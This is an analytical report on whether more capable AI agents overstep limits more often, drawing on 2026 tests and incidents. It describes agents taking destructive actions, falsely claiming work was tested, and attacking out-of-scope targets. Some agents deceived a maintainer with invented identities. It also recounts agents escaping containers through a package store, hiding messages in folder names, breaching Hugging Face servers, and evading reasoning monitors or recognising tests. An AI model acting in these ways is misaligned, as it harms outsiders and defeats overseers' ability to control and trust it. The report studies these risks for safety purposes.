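Bigger models won't necessarily solve the problem. Hägele and colleagues trained small networks of different sizes to imitate an optimisation procedure step by step, and larger networks reduced their systematic error faster than their random error. Averaging several answers to the same question reduced the random error roughly in proportion to the number of answers. This works for questions because nothing happens until someone uses the answer, but averaging can't undo an action an agent has already taken, such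 as deleting a folder.

### Destructive actions in Anthropic's tests

The largest reported improvement comes from Anthropic. In April 2026, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview described the model as the company's most capable so far. The figures below come from *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a page in an online guide to that document, and give results for successive models on a test of destructive actions in live ("production") systems.

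| Model | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 25.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.2% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 0.8% |

If every step carried the same risk and runs were equally long, the formula would imply that the error rate per step fell about 36-fold from Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview. Tasks could then become 36 times as long before the risk per task returned to 25%. But a destructive action often depends on one decision, such as whether to run a delete command. The risk then depends on the number of such decisions in a task, which may grow more slowly than the task's length.

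Another Anthropic test focused on those decisions. According to the guide's page *Claude Code*, Anthropic took transcripts in which its coding agent had taken a destructive action, and had Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview each continue from that point. A language model then judged whether the new action was destructive. On transcripts from Opus 4.6, Opus 4.6 chose a destructive action about 40% of the time and Mythos Preview about 15%. The ranges elsewhere on the page are 40–48% and 18–25%. These rates are far higher than would be expected in ordinary use because Anthropic picked transcripts that had already gone wrong.

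Mythos Preview therefore improves on Opus 4.6 about tenfold on one test and somewhat more than twofold on the other. If a dangerous decision is half as likely to end badly, the risk per task rises once tasks contain more than twice as many such decisions. With a tenfold improvement, tasks could contain almost ten times as many before the risk rose. We can't say whether giving Mythos Preview much longer tasks increases the risk without knowing which test is closer to real use.

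Training probably explains part of the drop. The guide reports that Anthropic's wider audit of behaviour found no undisclosed destructive actions by the final version of Mythos Preview, but several by earlier versions, which were presumably about as capable. The severity of the remaining failures also matters. The guide's *Overview* stresses that a more capable model can do more damage when it fails. A 31-fold drop in frequency, from 25% to 0.8%, would be cancelled out if the average failure became 31 times as harmful.

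Anthropic's next large gain in capability did not bring a similar improvement. The company's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) describes the most capable model it had trained by then. Anthropic judged the model's overall alignment roughly equal to that of Claude Opus 4.8, slightly behind Mythos Preview and ahead of all other earlier Claude models. Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of users' goals.

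The audit behind this judgement used about 2,900 simulated investigations of each model and also compared each model's behaviour across repeated scenarios. Mythos 5 was slightly less consistent than Mythos Preview, about as consistent as Opus 4.8, and far more consistent than the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. This is more encouraging than the results from Rabanser and colleagues, but it measures how similarly a model behaves each time, not how reliably it completes the task.

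Anthropic also lists errors that Mythos 5 made in the company's own work. The model reported that a software release was healthy without checking properly, and in another case said it had tested its work from end to end when it had not. A person might soon notice a false report like these in a short task, but in a long one the agent may build hundreds of steps on the faulty work before anyone looks.

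## Do more capable agents overstep their limits more often?

An agent that makes fewer mistakes can still overstep its limits when that helps it finish a task. Testers measure how often this happens by giving different models the same tasks, tools and rules, and their results from 2026 conflict. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, overstepped much less often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in the company's own tests, but much more often in a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models.

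### Cheating in security tests

AISI runs "capture the flag" tests like the one that o1-preview took in 2024, in which the agent's task is to break into a simulated system. Each task limits what the agent may attack and how. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported how often agents ignored those limits. AISI defines cheating as an out-of-scope or prohibited action that the agent takes to reach the goal by a shortcut the task should not permit. Examples include searching the internet for a solution and attacking the machine running the agent. Nobody had prompted the agents to cheat, and the definition doesn't require intent to deceive.

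A language model read the full record of each run, both reasoning and actions, and marked any cheating. AISI revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms and tested it on examples of cheating that people had found, to estimate how many it missed. The monitor may still miss some cases, so the reported rates are lower bounds.

Every model attempted to cheat in some runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of tests, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). But AISI found no clear trend in cheating as models became more capable. It concludes that cheating depends substantially on how developers train a model, including alignment training, which aims to make the model act as its developer and users intend.

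This is evidence against a simple rise with capability, but the overall rate can stay flat even if stronger agents are more likely to cheat when they are stuck. Agents have most reason to cheat then, and stronger agents get stuck less often. Suppose a weak agent gets stuck in 60 of 100 runs and cheats in 20% of those, while a strong agent gets stuck in 30 and cheats in 40% of those. Both cheat in 12% of all runs, although the strong agent is twice as likely to cheat when stuck. In the formula for expected incidents, the chance of an opportunity has halved and the attempt rate has doubled. AISI's figure is a share of all runs, so it combines the two.

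A similar problem arises if the monitor misses more of one model's cheating than another's. If it catches 90% of one model's cheating and 60% of another's, a recorded rate of 12% means a true rate of about 13% for the first and 20% for the second. AISI found that agents often didn't mention the cheating in their written reasoning. When AISI asked them about it afterwards, they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some models may therefore be harder to catch than others.

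In the most striking case, AISI had misconfigured a task so that it was impossible to solve. The agent kept looking for ways to cheat and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's testing infrastructure, which set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but AISI says it could have worked against less secure infrastructure.

### Simulated attacks on outsiders

AISI's next test put every agent in that kind of dead end. The agent faced a very hard simulated security challenge where earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that the agent also received a summary of the failed attempts. Other language models wrote the responses to the agent's commands, so no real system was at risk. AISI switched off the model's cyber classifiers, the filters that normally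 block dangerous activity.

AISI tested whether AI agents would try a supply-chain attack, which means getting malicious code into software that other people rely on, even though that software was outside the scope of the challenge. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra is also better at hacking than Sol. In Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), Astra broke into a well-defended simulated network in every completed run, while Sol failed every time.

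Among these three OpenAI models, the newer and more capable ones overstepped their limits more often. But a completed attack requires both an attempt and the skill to finish it, and GPT-5.5 may have tried and failed. Skill probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because AISI also says that Astra took a range of unsanctioned actions, such as inventing identities to deceive developers, at a higher rate than both older models.

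OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports different numbers for the same evaluation. Astra showed the behaviour in 60 of 499 runs (12.0%) when the instructions didn't mention whether the internet was in scope, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out more explicitly. A rate of 29.2% would mean about 146 attacks in those 499 runs, so that figure can't describe them unless the attacks were counted differently. A stricter definition wouldn't explain the higher figure, since completed attacks should be rarer than attacks of any kind.

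The two figures most likely come from separate sets of runs, perhaps with different scenarios, but neither Help Net Security's article nor OpenAI's summary explains the difference. If each model had the same number of runs, the rates of 29.2% and 6.3% may come from as few as 48 runs per model, with 14 attacks by Astra and 3 by Sol. Even with so few runs, the gap would be unlikely to arise by chance, though the exact rates would be uncertain. The larger experiment shows how much the wording of the scope matters, but OpenAI reports it only for Astra, so we don't know whether clearer instructions would have removed the gap between the models.

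Astra asked for permission before overstepping 81% of the time, according to OpenAI, while Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. An automated reply told Astra to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

If a person answers Astra's questions, they would presumably stop many of the attacks counted in the 29.2% by refusing, whereas Sol would not give anyone the chance to refuse. Astra's higher rate is more relevant to an agent that runs overnight with automatic replies, which is closer to AISI's set-up.

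### The same behaviour on the live internet

AISI based the simulation on recent cases in which models had attacked real open-source projects. It had seen such a case in its own tests that July. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to break into two simulated networks. The models had real internet access so that they could download tools. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people, organisations or services.

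| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used several invented identities to pressure its volunteer maintainer, who rejected the code. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and found no evidence of real harm.

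Mythos 5 overstepped in 21% of its runs and Sol in 3%. Both models are highly capable, so the difference between them is weak evidence about the effect of capability. None of the other five models overstepped, but this is also weak evidence because they averaged only about nine runs each. A model with Mythos 5's rate would get through nine runs without overstepping about 12% of the time.

The runs weren't independent, either. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, which left accounts and messages that later agents found and used. According to OpenAI's own account of the test (OpenAI, 2026), one of Sol's two actions began with an access token that another developer's agent had left in public, so Sol's count might have been lower without it.

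An obvious objection is that this behavior is unsurprising, because an agent with a hard goal will probably use any available route to it that no rule forbids. AISI told the agents to act as security experts, gave them internet access and switched off the classifiers. The prompt listed the networks in scope and several systems out of scope, but OpenAI says the prompt didn't tell the agents how they could use the internet. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to treat the task as impossible unless it left the intended scope.

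AISI accepts much of this and says its design choices partly enabled the behaviour. But agents also overstepped in some runs where they had the instructions they needed to solve the task as intended. And few people would think a list of simulated networks permits an agent to deceive a stranger unconnected to the exercise. The objection explains the high rate better than it explains why Mythos 5 behaved so differently from Sol. The faulty prompts could still have contributed to that difference, because AISI's post doesn't give the number each model received.

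AISI had judged the same open access acceptable for earlier generations of models, and now says it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as capabilities advanced. Its controls stayed the same in form while the models changed, which is the situation this report asks about. However, nobody ran the older models often enough in the same test to give a rate for comparison.

### OpenAI's tests of Astra and Sol

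OpenAI compared Sol and Astra on tasks much closer to ordinary work. It took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex and had each model redo only the last turn, which could include many actions. Its earlier comparison of GPT-5.5 with Sol also replaced only the last turn. A language model simulated the tools' responses and could run code in a reconstructed copy of the workspace.

OpenAI's monitor graded each result from 0 to 4 for misaligned behaviour. Level 3 covers behaviour that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking or disabling a monitoring system. Sol received 73 flags at that level, about one in 740 tasks, and Astra received 34, about one in 1,600. Neither reached level 4, which OpenAI reserves for behaviour that is part of a broader misaligned plan. Astra also received milder flags on fewer tasks than Sol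 (13.62% against 19.46%), although it searched for login credentials more often.

Astra's 34 flags included familiar kinds of overreach. When an employee asked it to investigate duplicate notifications, Astra took a service's secret credential and used it to read messages. In another task, it changed a safeguard that was blocking an urgent release. OpenAI thinks such behaviour in coding comes mostly from eagerness to finish the task and from treating anything not clearly forbidden as allowed.

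A difference of 34 to 73 is too large to be chance, but differences in behaviour may not explain all of it. The monitor relied on each model's written reasoning to judge misalignment, and OpenAI reports in the same document that Astra is less likely than Sol to write incriminating things in its reasoning. If the monitor's detection rate for serious violations was less than about 47% as high for Astra as for Sol, Astra would have had more of them. That seems unlikely for the most destructive actions, which are usually visible without the reasoning, but more plausible for subtle ones. Each model also ran with its own system prompt, so the model was not quite the only thing that changed.

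OpenAI's workplace tests count harmful outcomes and depend less on what the model writes in its reasoning. Agents worked in realistic messaging, browsing, project-management and sales applications, on tasks with deliberately ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. Every task could be completed safely. In the tests for unauthorised transactions, Sol made them 38.0% of the time and Astra 6.8% when no policy told the agent when to ask for confirmation. With the policy, which users get by default, the rates were 7.4% for Sol and 4.3% for Astra.

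In three further tests, an agent faced an obstacle. In the first, a second model had just refused the agent permission to run a command, and OpenAI counted any attempt to retry the command or get around the refusal. In the second, the agent had met a barrier such as an access error. The third used some of the hardest problems from ExploitGym, an academic set of hacking tasks, and planted a second, easier target in a system the agent had no permission to attack. Sol attacked the planted target in more than half of the runs. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem honestly in 1.3% of cases.

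The table gives the main results for both models. Lower is better in every row, and each model ran the three obstacle tests at its maximum reasoning effort.

| What the test counts | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Serious flags on employees' Codex tasks | 0.135% | 0.063% |
| Unauthorised transactions, no confirmation policy | 38.0% | 6.8% |
| Unauthorised transactions, with the policy | 7.4% | 4.3% |
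| Attempts to get round a refused command | 5% | 0% |
| Attempts to get round a barrier or warning | 64% | 19% |
| Attacks on the planted target | 55.4% | 0% |
| AISI: completed supply-chain attacks | 6.3% | 29.2% |

When OpenAI launched Astra, it gave Sol's figure for the planted target as 48%. The 55.4% figure is for maximum effort, so the 48% probably covers other settings as well. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* pointed out that the launch announcement left out AISI's result. The system card released with the announcement did include an AISI result.

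### Ordinary tasks and dead ends

Perhaps Astra behaves better on ordinary work but worse when it is stuck. The Codex and workplace tasks nearly always had a legitimate way forward, while every earlier attempt at AISI's challenge had failed. A more persistent agent would behave the same as a less persistent one until it ran out of permitted options, and only then be more likely to overstep its limits.

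OpenAI's obstacle tests count against this explanation. A refusal or an access error leaves an agent stuck, at least for the moment, and Astra was less likely than Sol to push past either. The planted-target test is even closer to AISI's test. Both gave the agent a hacking problem it was unlikely to solve, offered an easier route outside the assignment, and left out the cyber safeguards that users' versions have. Yet the models ranked in opposite orders on the two tests, which difficulty alone can't explain.

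### How clearly someone stated the limit

Clearer instructions reduced Astra's supply-chain attacks from 12.0% of runs to 0.4%, a thirtyfold drop. Astra and Sol differ by less than fivefold in AISI's other figures. At least in this scenario, the wording of the limit seems to matter more than the choice between the two models.

The confirmation policy had a similar effect on transactions, cutting Sol's rate by about four-fifths and Astra's by about a third. The gap between them shrank from 31 percentage points to 3. One reading is that Sol's training left it less able to infer that it should ask before spending money, though it mostly followed the rule once it had one. A deployer without such a rule would see a much larger improvement from switching to Astra than one who already had it.

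This partly explains the conflict. A refused command comes with an explicit message not to try anything similar, while AISI's first version didn't mention the internet. But nobody had explicitly told the agents to leave the planted target alone either, since OpenAI presents that as a limit a well-aligned model should infer. Astra inferred it every time. It didn't reliably infer that software on the internet was off limits, even though it considered the question of scope in every one of the subset of runs that AISI examined.

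### What each developer trained against

Safety training could have taught Astra to respect some kinds of limit much better than others. OpenAI penalised cheating and unauthorised actions during training, and trained Astra to be careful with consequential actions and to follow the confirmation policy. It says it didn't design training exercises to match the planted-target test, and built the tests of refusals and warnings after training had finished. Astra's good results on these tests suggest that the training carried over to new situations.

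OpenAI trained Astra to ask permission before taking a consequential action, but that training may have carried over only partly to AISI's scenario. Astra asked in most of AISI's runs, then accepted an answer that nobody had thought about. This is a guess, but it would explain how a model could be more careful in form than its predecessor and still do more damage.

OpenAI's workplace tests also allow a comparison between three models of the same generation. Sol scores highest on OpenAI's benchmark of professional medical questions, followed by Terra and then Luna. Without the confirmation policy, their rates of misaligned outcomes were 18.8% for Sol, 13.5% for Terra and 19.7% for Luna. With the policy, Sol's rate was the highest and Terra's was still the lowest. The medical benchmark is a crude measure of what an agent can do, and OpenAI doesn't say that the three models had identical safety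 training. Still, if capability had a strong effect in either direction, Terra's rate would probably fall between the other two.

Astra, from the next generation, scored 3.4% on the same test, a much bigger change than any difference within the older generation. OpenAI changed the alignment training from start to finish between the two generations. These results fit AISI's conclusion that how often a model cheats depends on how its developer trains it, not just on its capability.

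### When the model recognises a test

These results all come from tests, and Astra often shows signs of recognising that it is being tested. In the Codex comparison, Astra mentioned a possible evaluation in its reasoning in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. A model might behave better when it expects to be graded, so Astra's low rates may partly reflect its better recognition of tests. OpenAI checked this by removing every task in which either model mentioned a test. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, compared with 53% fewer across all tasks.

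That check is somewhat reassuring, but it only removes cases in which a model wrote down its suspicion that it was being tested. Apollo Research, an outside group that tested Astra for deception and sabotage, found explicit signs of test awareness in 50.6% of its samples at maximum effort. Apollo saw low rates of misbehaviour, but it did not consider them substantial evidence either way because test awareness was so common and it had only a few days for testing.

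Recognizing a test can push the results in either direction. An agent that suspects a trap has reason to avoid an unguarded target, but one that thinks the whole internet is simulated may conclude that attacking it harms nobody. In AISI's runs, Astra often considered that its environment might be a simulation, sometimes because it had noticed real inaccuracies. The same awareness could have lowered its rate on OpenAI's planted target and raised it in AISI's test. This may be the best single explanation for the reversed ranking, but it is untested. AISI said in September that it was running further experiments on how the suspicion affects Astra's behavior.

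If it does explain the reversal, the AISI figure overstates how often Astra would attack real outsiders. The behaviour could still be harmful, because models can mistake real systems for simulated ones, and an agent that attacks only what looks simulated is safe only if it never makes that mistake. In incidents that Anthropic reviewed, its evaluation partner had told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access when they were connected to the real internet.

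### The models after Astra

In late September OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model meant to handle harder tasks with less help, because of its behaviour in internal tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had improved on "model laziness" but fell short on staying within its scope and authorisation, and on telling users what it had done (The Irish Times, *ChatGPT maker OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model sometimes continued without asking permission and used outside tools when that was unsafe.

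Laziness in this sense means giving up when a task gets difficult. Training a model out of it makes the model more persistent, which leads it to look for ways around obstacles. Jain called this a trade-off, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). If she is right, the same training can increase both capability and overreach without either causing the other. OpenAI has published no rates for GPT-6.1 Astra, so outsiders can't tell how much worse it was than GPT-6 Astra or whether it was still better than Sol.

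The decision also affects how to read every comparison between released models. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it holds models back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards, and that it now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. Suppose a developer trains four successive models, two of which overstep more than the one before, and releases only the other two. The public would see steady improvement, although half of the increases in capability had made behaviour worse. The withheld models don't matter to someone choosing a product, but they matter as much as the released ones to someone studying the effects of greater capability.

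OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the model scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of multistep professional work, at less than a third of the cost. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's summary that the new model performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, particularly those of agentic work. But it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports, showed more signs of recognising tests, and was better at evading monitoring of its reasoning in some tests.

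At face value, the new model is more capable but oversteps about as often as the last one. Thezvi concludes that developers are losing ground, because scores are similar while the tests have become more misleading. As a hypothetical example, suppose a model never oversteps when it recognises a test, and the old version recognises 10% of tests while the new one recognises 50%. If both overstep in 9% of all test runs, the old model oversteps in 10% of the runs it doesn't recognise as tests, and the new model in 18%. This argument assumes that models behave better when they recognise a test, which AISI's simulations give some reason to doubt.

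## Do the same controls stop fewer attempts by more capable agents?

Expected incidents depend on how often an agent oversteps, but also on how often its attempts succeed. Testers can measure the success rate by setting different models against the same obstacle. AISI uses "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step takeover of a company network that would take a person about 20 hours. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), AISI reported that Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and Claude Mythos Preview completed 22. Mythos Preview was also the first model to take over the whole network, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

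AISI reports that a later version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. A rise from 3 to 6 could easily be luck, but the later version also completed a second network, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. Both versions had the same name, so a deployer could end up with a stronger agent without changing the model name in a settings file.

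Small gains in skill compound over a long attack. If the 32 steps were independent, raising the chance of passing each one from 95% to 98% would raise the chance of completing them all from 19% to 52%.

These results measure ability to attack, not willingness. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* quotes AISI as saying it explicitly directed the model to attack and gave it network access to do so. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* points out that the network also had no active defenders or security monitoring, which made it easier to attack. But better defences can fail just as abruptly, as AISI's hardened network did when GPT-6 Astra replaced GPT-5.6 Sol.

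### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents at OpenAI got past real controls that nobody had asked them to attack. OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model of similar size, which it had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. In each task of the test, ExploitGym, an agent gets a program with a known vulnerability and must exploit it to capture a flag. OpenAI had switched off its cyber classifiers to see the models' full ability, so it relied on isolation to prevent harm.

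Each agent worked in its own container, with no direct internet connection and no intended way to contact the others. To install software, it could request packages from Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI ran inside its research network. Artifactory could fetch material from outside that network, so it was a possible route to the internet.

Agents had begun testing that route two months earlier. On 8 May, during training, an agent was given a spreadsheet task that needed files it couldn't reach. It tried to make Artifactory connect to the internet on its behalf and failed. Four days later, another agent left a note in Artifactory asking for a missing file, and other agents began to find such notes and add their own. They could share notes without hacking because OpenAI had given them all the same Artifactory login. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through Artifactory, partly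 by using information from the notes.

On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym used a previously unknown vulnerability to gain administrator access to Artifactory. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. OpenAI's responders traced the alert to ExploitGym and saw that agents were exchanging notes, but the on-call staff advised that the run could continue. On 4 July, the agents' heavy traffic crashed Artifactory. OpenAI took it offline, blocked the vulnerable paths, withdrew the shared login from new runs and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these and other signs as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

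Agents were back on the internet on 8 July. They had also found a new way to exchange notes, by creating folders in Artifactory and writing messages in the folder names. On 9 July, an agent broke out of its container and tried to go online. OpenAI's network controls blocked it, but it got round them through Artifactory.

The agents reasoned that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might hold material about their tasks. On 10 July, one found 14 users' login credentials in a public dataset and posted them for the others. The next day, agents uploaded datasets designed first to make Hugging Face's servers expose their files, and then to make the servers run commands. Less than 13 hours after first running code on one server, agents had administrator access to several clusters of machines. They ran code on 41 of the servers that process datasets and downloaded four private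 code repositories.

Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. On 19 July, an alert about agents attacking OpenAI's infrastructure led to a new investigation. OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion, nine days after they first ran commands on the company's servers.

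### What METR and Redwood Research found

OpenAI invited two METR staff and a Redwood Research employee to examine the agents' records at its offices for six days in all. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the main message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on the research model and 5% on Sol.

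Impossible tasks caused much of this. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had solved in OpenAI's tests, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer it let them work.

The agents didn't need the attack to pass, because within hours they had worked out the formula for the flags. They didn't simply submit the answers because they predicted that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject flags obtained that way, though OpenAI had no such check.

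OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions online, while METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Both motives were common. Of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, 97 expressed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions. Agents running on Sol made these classifications, and METR had little time to check them. METR had found that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and Sol was one of the models under investigation.

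### Which barriers took skill to pass

The breach involved several controls, and the agents needed very different amounts of skill to get past them.

| Control | What happened | Skill needed |
|---|---|---|
| No direct internet access | Agents went through unknown vulnerabilities in Artifactory | High |
| Separation between agents | Agents left notes using ordinary permissions | Low |
| Security alerts at OpenAI | Staff saw an alert in June and let the run continue | None |
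| Hugging Face's server permissions | Agents combined leaked logins with new vulnerabilities | High |
| Withdrawal of stolen credentials | Agents lost their access | It held |
| Protection of earlier transcript entries | Agents tried to edit them, apparently without success | It held up to 13 July |

A more capable agent has a clear advantage only in the rows that require high skill, but that advantage can be large. OpenAI's July repairs closed the routes it knew about, and within two days agents were using others. A weaker agent that could only follow published instructions would probably have stayed contained for longer.

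Practice during training also matters. OpenAI says the agents that built the July message board had trained during the weeks when an earlier board and internet access were available through Artifactory. In one of the research model's training runs, attempts to probe infrastructure outside the task became more common over time because some of them earned reward. The model had learned to attack this kind of environment, so part of its success may not carry over to networks it has never seen. OpenAI describes the research model as similar in size to Sol, so training probably explains the difference in their behaviour better than size does.

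Agents running on the two models attacked the same Hugging Face servers. One Sol agent reproduced an attack developed by the research model's agents and ran code on a server, but permission checks stopped it from reading further secrets. An agent running on the research model gained full control of a similar machine. This difference is consistent with the same permissions stopping fewer attempts by agents that are better at hacking. But persistence or luck could also explain it, because only one Sol agent is being compared with a group that included hundreds of agents running on the research model.

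Agents that share what they learn can make a barrier less effective even when none of them becomes more skilled. Suppose 1,000 agents each have a 0.1% chance of finding a way through. If they can't communicate, one gets through on average. If the first to find a way tells all the others in time, all 1,000 get through whenever at least one finds it. The chance of that is 63% (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), so an average of 632 get through. The barrier then stops only 37% of attempts on average, although it would still stop 99.9% of them if each agent relied on its own efforts.

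Artifactory's record in May fits this example. It stopped an attempt to reach the internet on 8 May but had failed to stop others by 26 May, after agents had shared what they knew. Testing one agent at a time would have missed much of that change. METR saw the same effect in July, when agents volunteered for experiments whose results could help the other agents, even though the experiments were likely to ruin their own runs.

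### Four break-ins during Anthropic's tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. Anthropic found three incidents, the earliest from April 2026, across six runs. It later found a fourth, from January 2026, among transcripts its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

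All four cases happened in capture-the-flag exercises built by the same outside partner. A misconfiguration had left Claude connected to the internet, contrary to its prompts, and none of the prompts listed which systems it was allowed to attack.

| Model | Runs | What the agent did | What happened when the target looked real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, early version | 1 | Broke into outside systems after it couldn't abort its task | Anthropic has not yet analysed this in depth |
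| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Attacked a real company that shared its fictional target's name, and took data | It recognised the company as real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems | It decided that it was still in a simulation |
| Internal research model | 1 | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | It eventually stopped |

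Unlike OpenAI's agents, these had an open connection and didn't need to break out. In the three incidents from the first review, they used basic techniques against the companies, such as guessing weak passwords and exploiting pages that required no login. Many weaker models could probably have done the same. Because the connection was already open, these incidents don't show a control becoming less effective as agents improve.

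Mythos 5's run shows how a persistent agent can get past a series of small obstacles. To publish its package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, it needed an account, and therefore an email address. The first email services it tried required a phone number, so it looked for a free one and then for money to buy one. When that failed, it found a free email provider that PyPI hadn't blocked. A less persistent agent might have given up at any of these points. PyPI's automatic security system removed the package after about an hour, which limited the damage, but 15 systems had already run it.

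Anthropic's later analysis weakens the hopeful pattern it first saw in these cases, in which only the newest of the three models in its July account stopped. When Anthropic reran the research model from points partway through the incident, the model continued the attack in most of the reruns. The research model and Mythos 5 were also about equally capable, so capability would not explain why only one of them stopped.

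### Had weaker models run in the same conditions?

To show that greater capability made these breaches more likely, a developer would need evidence that weaker models caused fewer incidents under the same faulty isolation. Anthropic's review may not provide this evidence, although it covers many thousands of runs and Anthropic had been running cyber tests since February 2025, beginning with Claude Sonnet 3.7.

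Incidents occurred in six of 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500, but that isn't the rate for any one model or for the misconfigured exercises. The total includes every run in which Anthropic thought Claude could have gone online, while all the incidents came from one partner's exercises. Anthropic's July account doesn't break the total down by model, so older models may have had the same open connection thousands of times without causing harm, or hardly ever.

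A few runs without an incident would be weak evidence that an older model causes incidents less often. If the true rate for the newer models were 1 in 23,500, an older model would need about 70,000 runs without an incident to show with 95% confidence that its rate was lower. Fewer runs would be enough if they used the exercises that led to incidents and the rate on those exercises was much higher. That seems likely, since Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four runs of one exercise.

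In the January incident, an early version of Opus 4.6, a considerably weaker model than Mythos 5, broke into real systems in the same kind of faulty environment. This is the best evidence on weaker models, and it counts against the idea that incidents like this begin only at Mythos 5's level of capability. It is a single case, so it doesn't show how often weaker models would cause such incidents.

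Anthropic has since compared some models in one simulated exercise based on the incidents. Models could solve the task only by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The environment was the same for each model, but the comparison measures how often models attempt harmful actions more than how well any control stops them. The models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

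OpenAI's July runs may offer a better comparison. METR says they involved several models and that all or nearly all of the attackers ran on two of them. If the other models were weaker and made many runs, the fact that few or none of them joined the attack would support the idea that capability raised the risk. The research model accounted for 95% of the attackers, but if it also made 19 runs for every run by Sol, its agents were no more likely to join in than Sol's. Comparing the models properly would require the number of runs, time limits and impossible tasks for each one.

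### Agents told to hack

The objection to AISI's live-internet test applies here too. People had told all these agents to hack and put them in environments with serious faults, so the breaches may not reveal much about agents in ordinary jobs. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was mapping out what it could do.

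But an instruction to hack one target does not authorise an attack on another, and many of OpenAI's agents recognised this. ExploitGym's instructions allowed agents to exploit only the specified vulnerability. One agent wrote in its reasoning, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that the attack was out of scope but continued because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. METR found that a few agents considered alerting a person, but it found none that tried.

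Opus 4.7's behaviour is closer to the sceptical account, because the model treated the real company as part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorised, it went ahead much less often. Mythos 5's behaviour is harder to excuse, because clearer signs that the environment was real hardly changed its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

The doubt matters most when predicting how often such breaches will happen in ordinary use. OpenAI says in preliminary results that agents in ExploitGym attempted to compromise infrastructure over 100 times less often when they ran with the software and system prompt that customers get. A second model that reviews risky actions would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI checked. Customers' agents usually have those protections, and few are told to break into systems.

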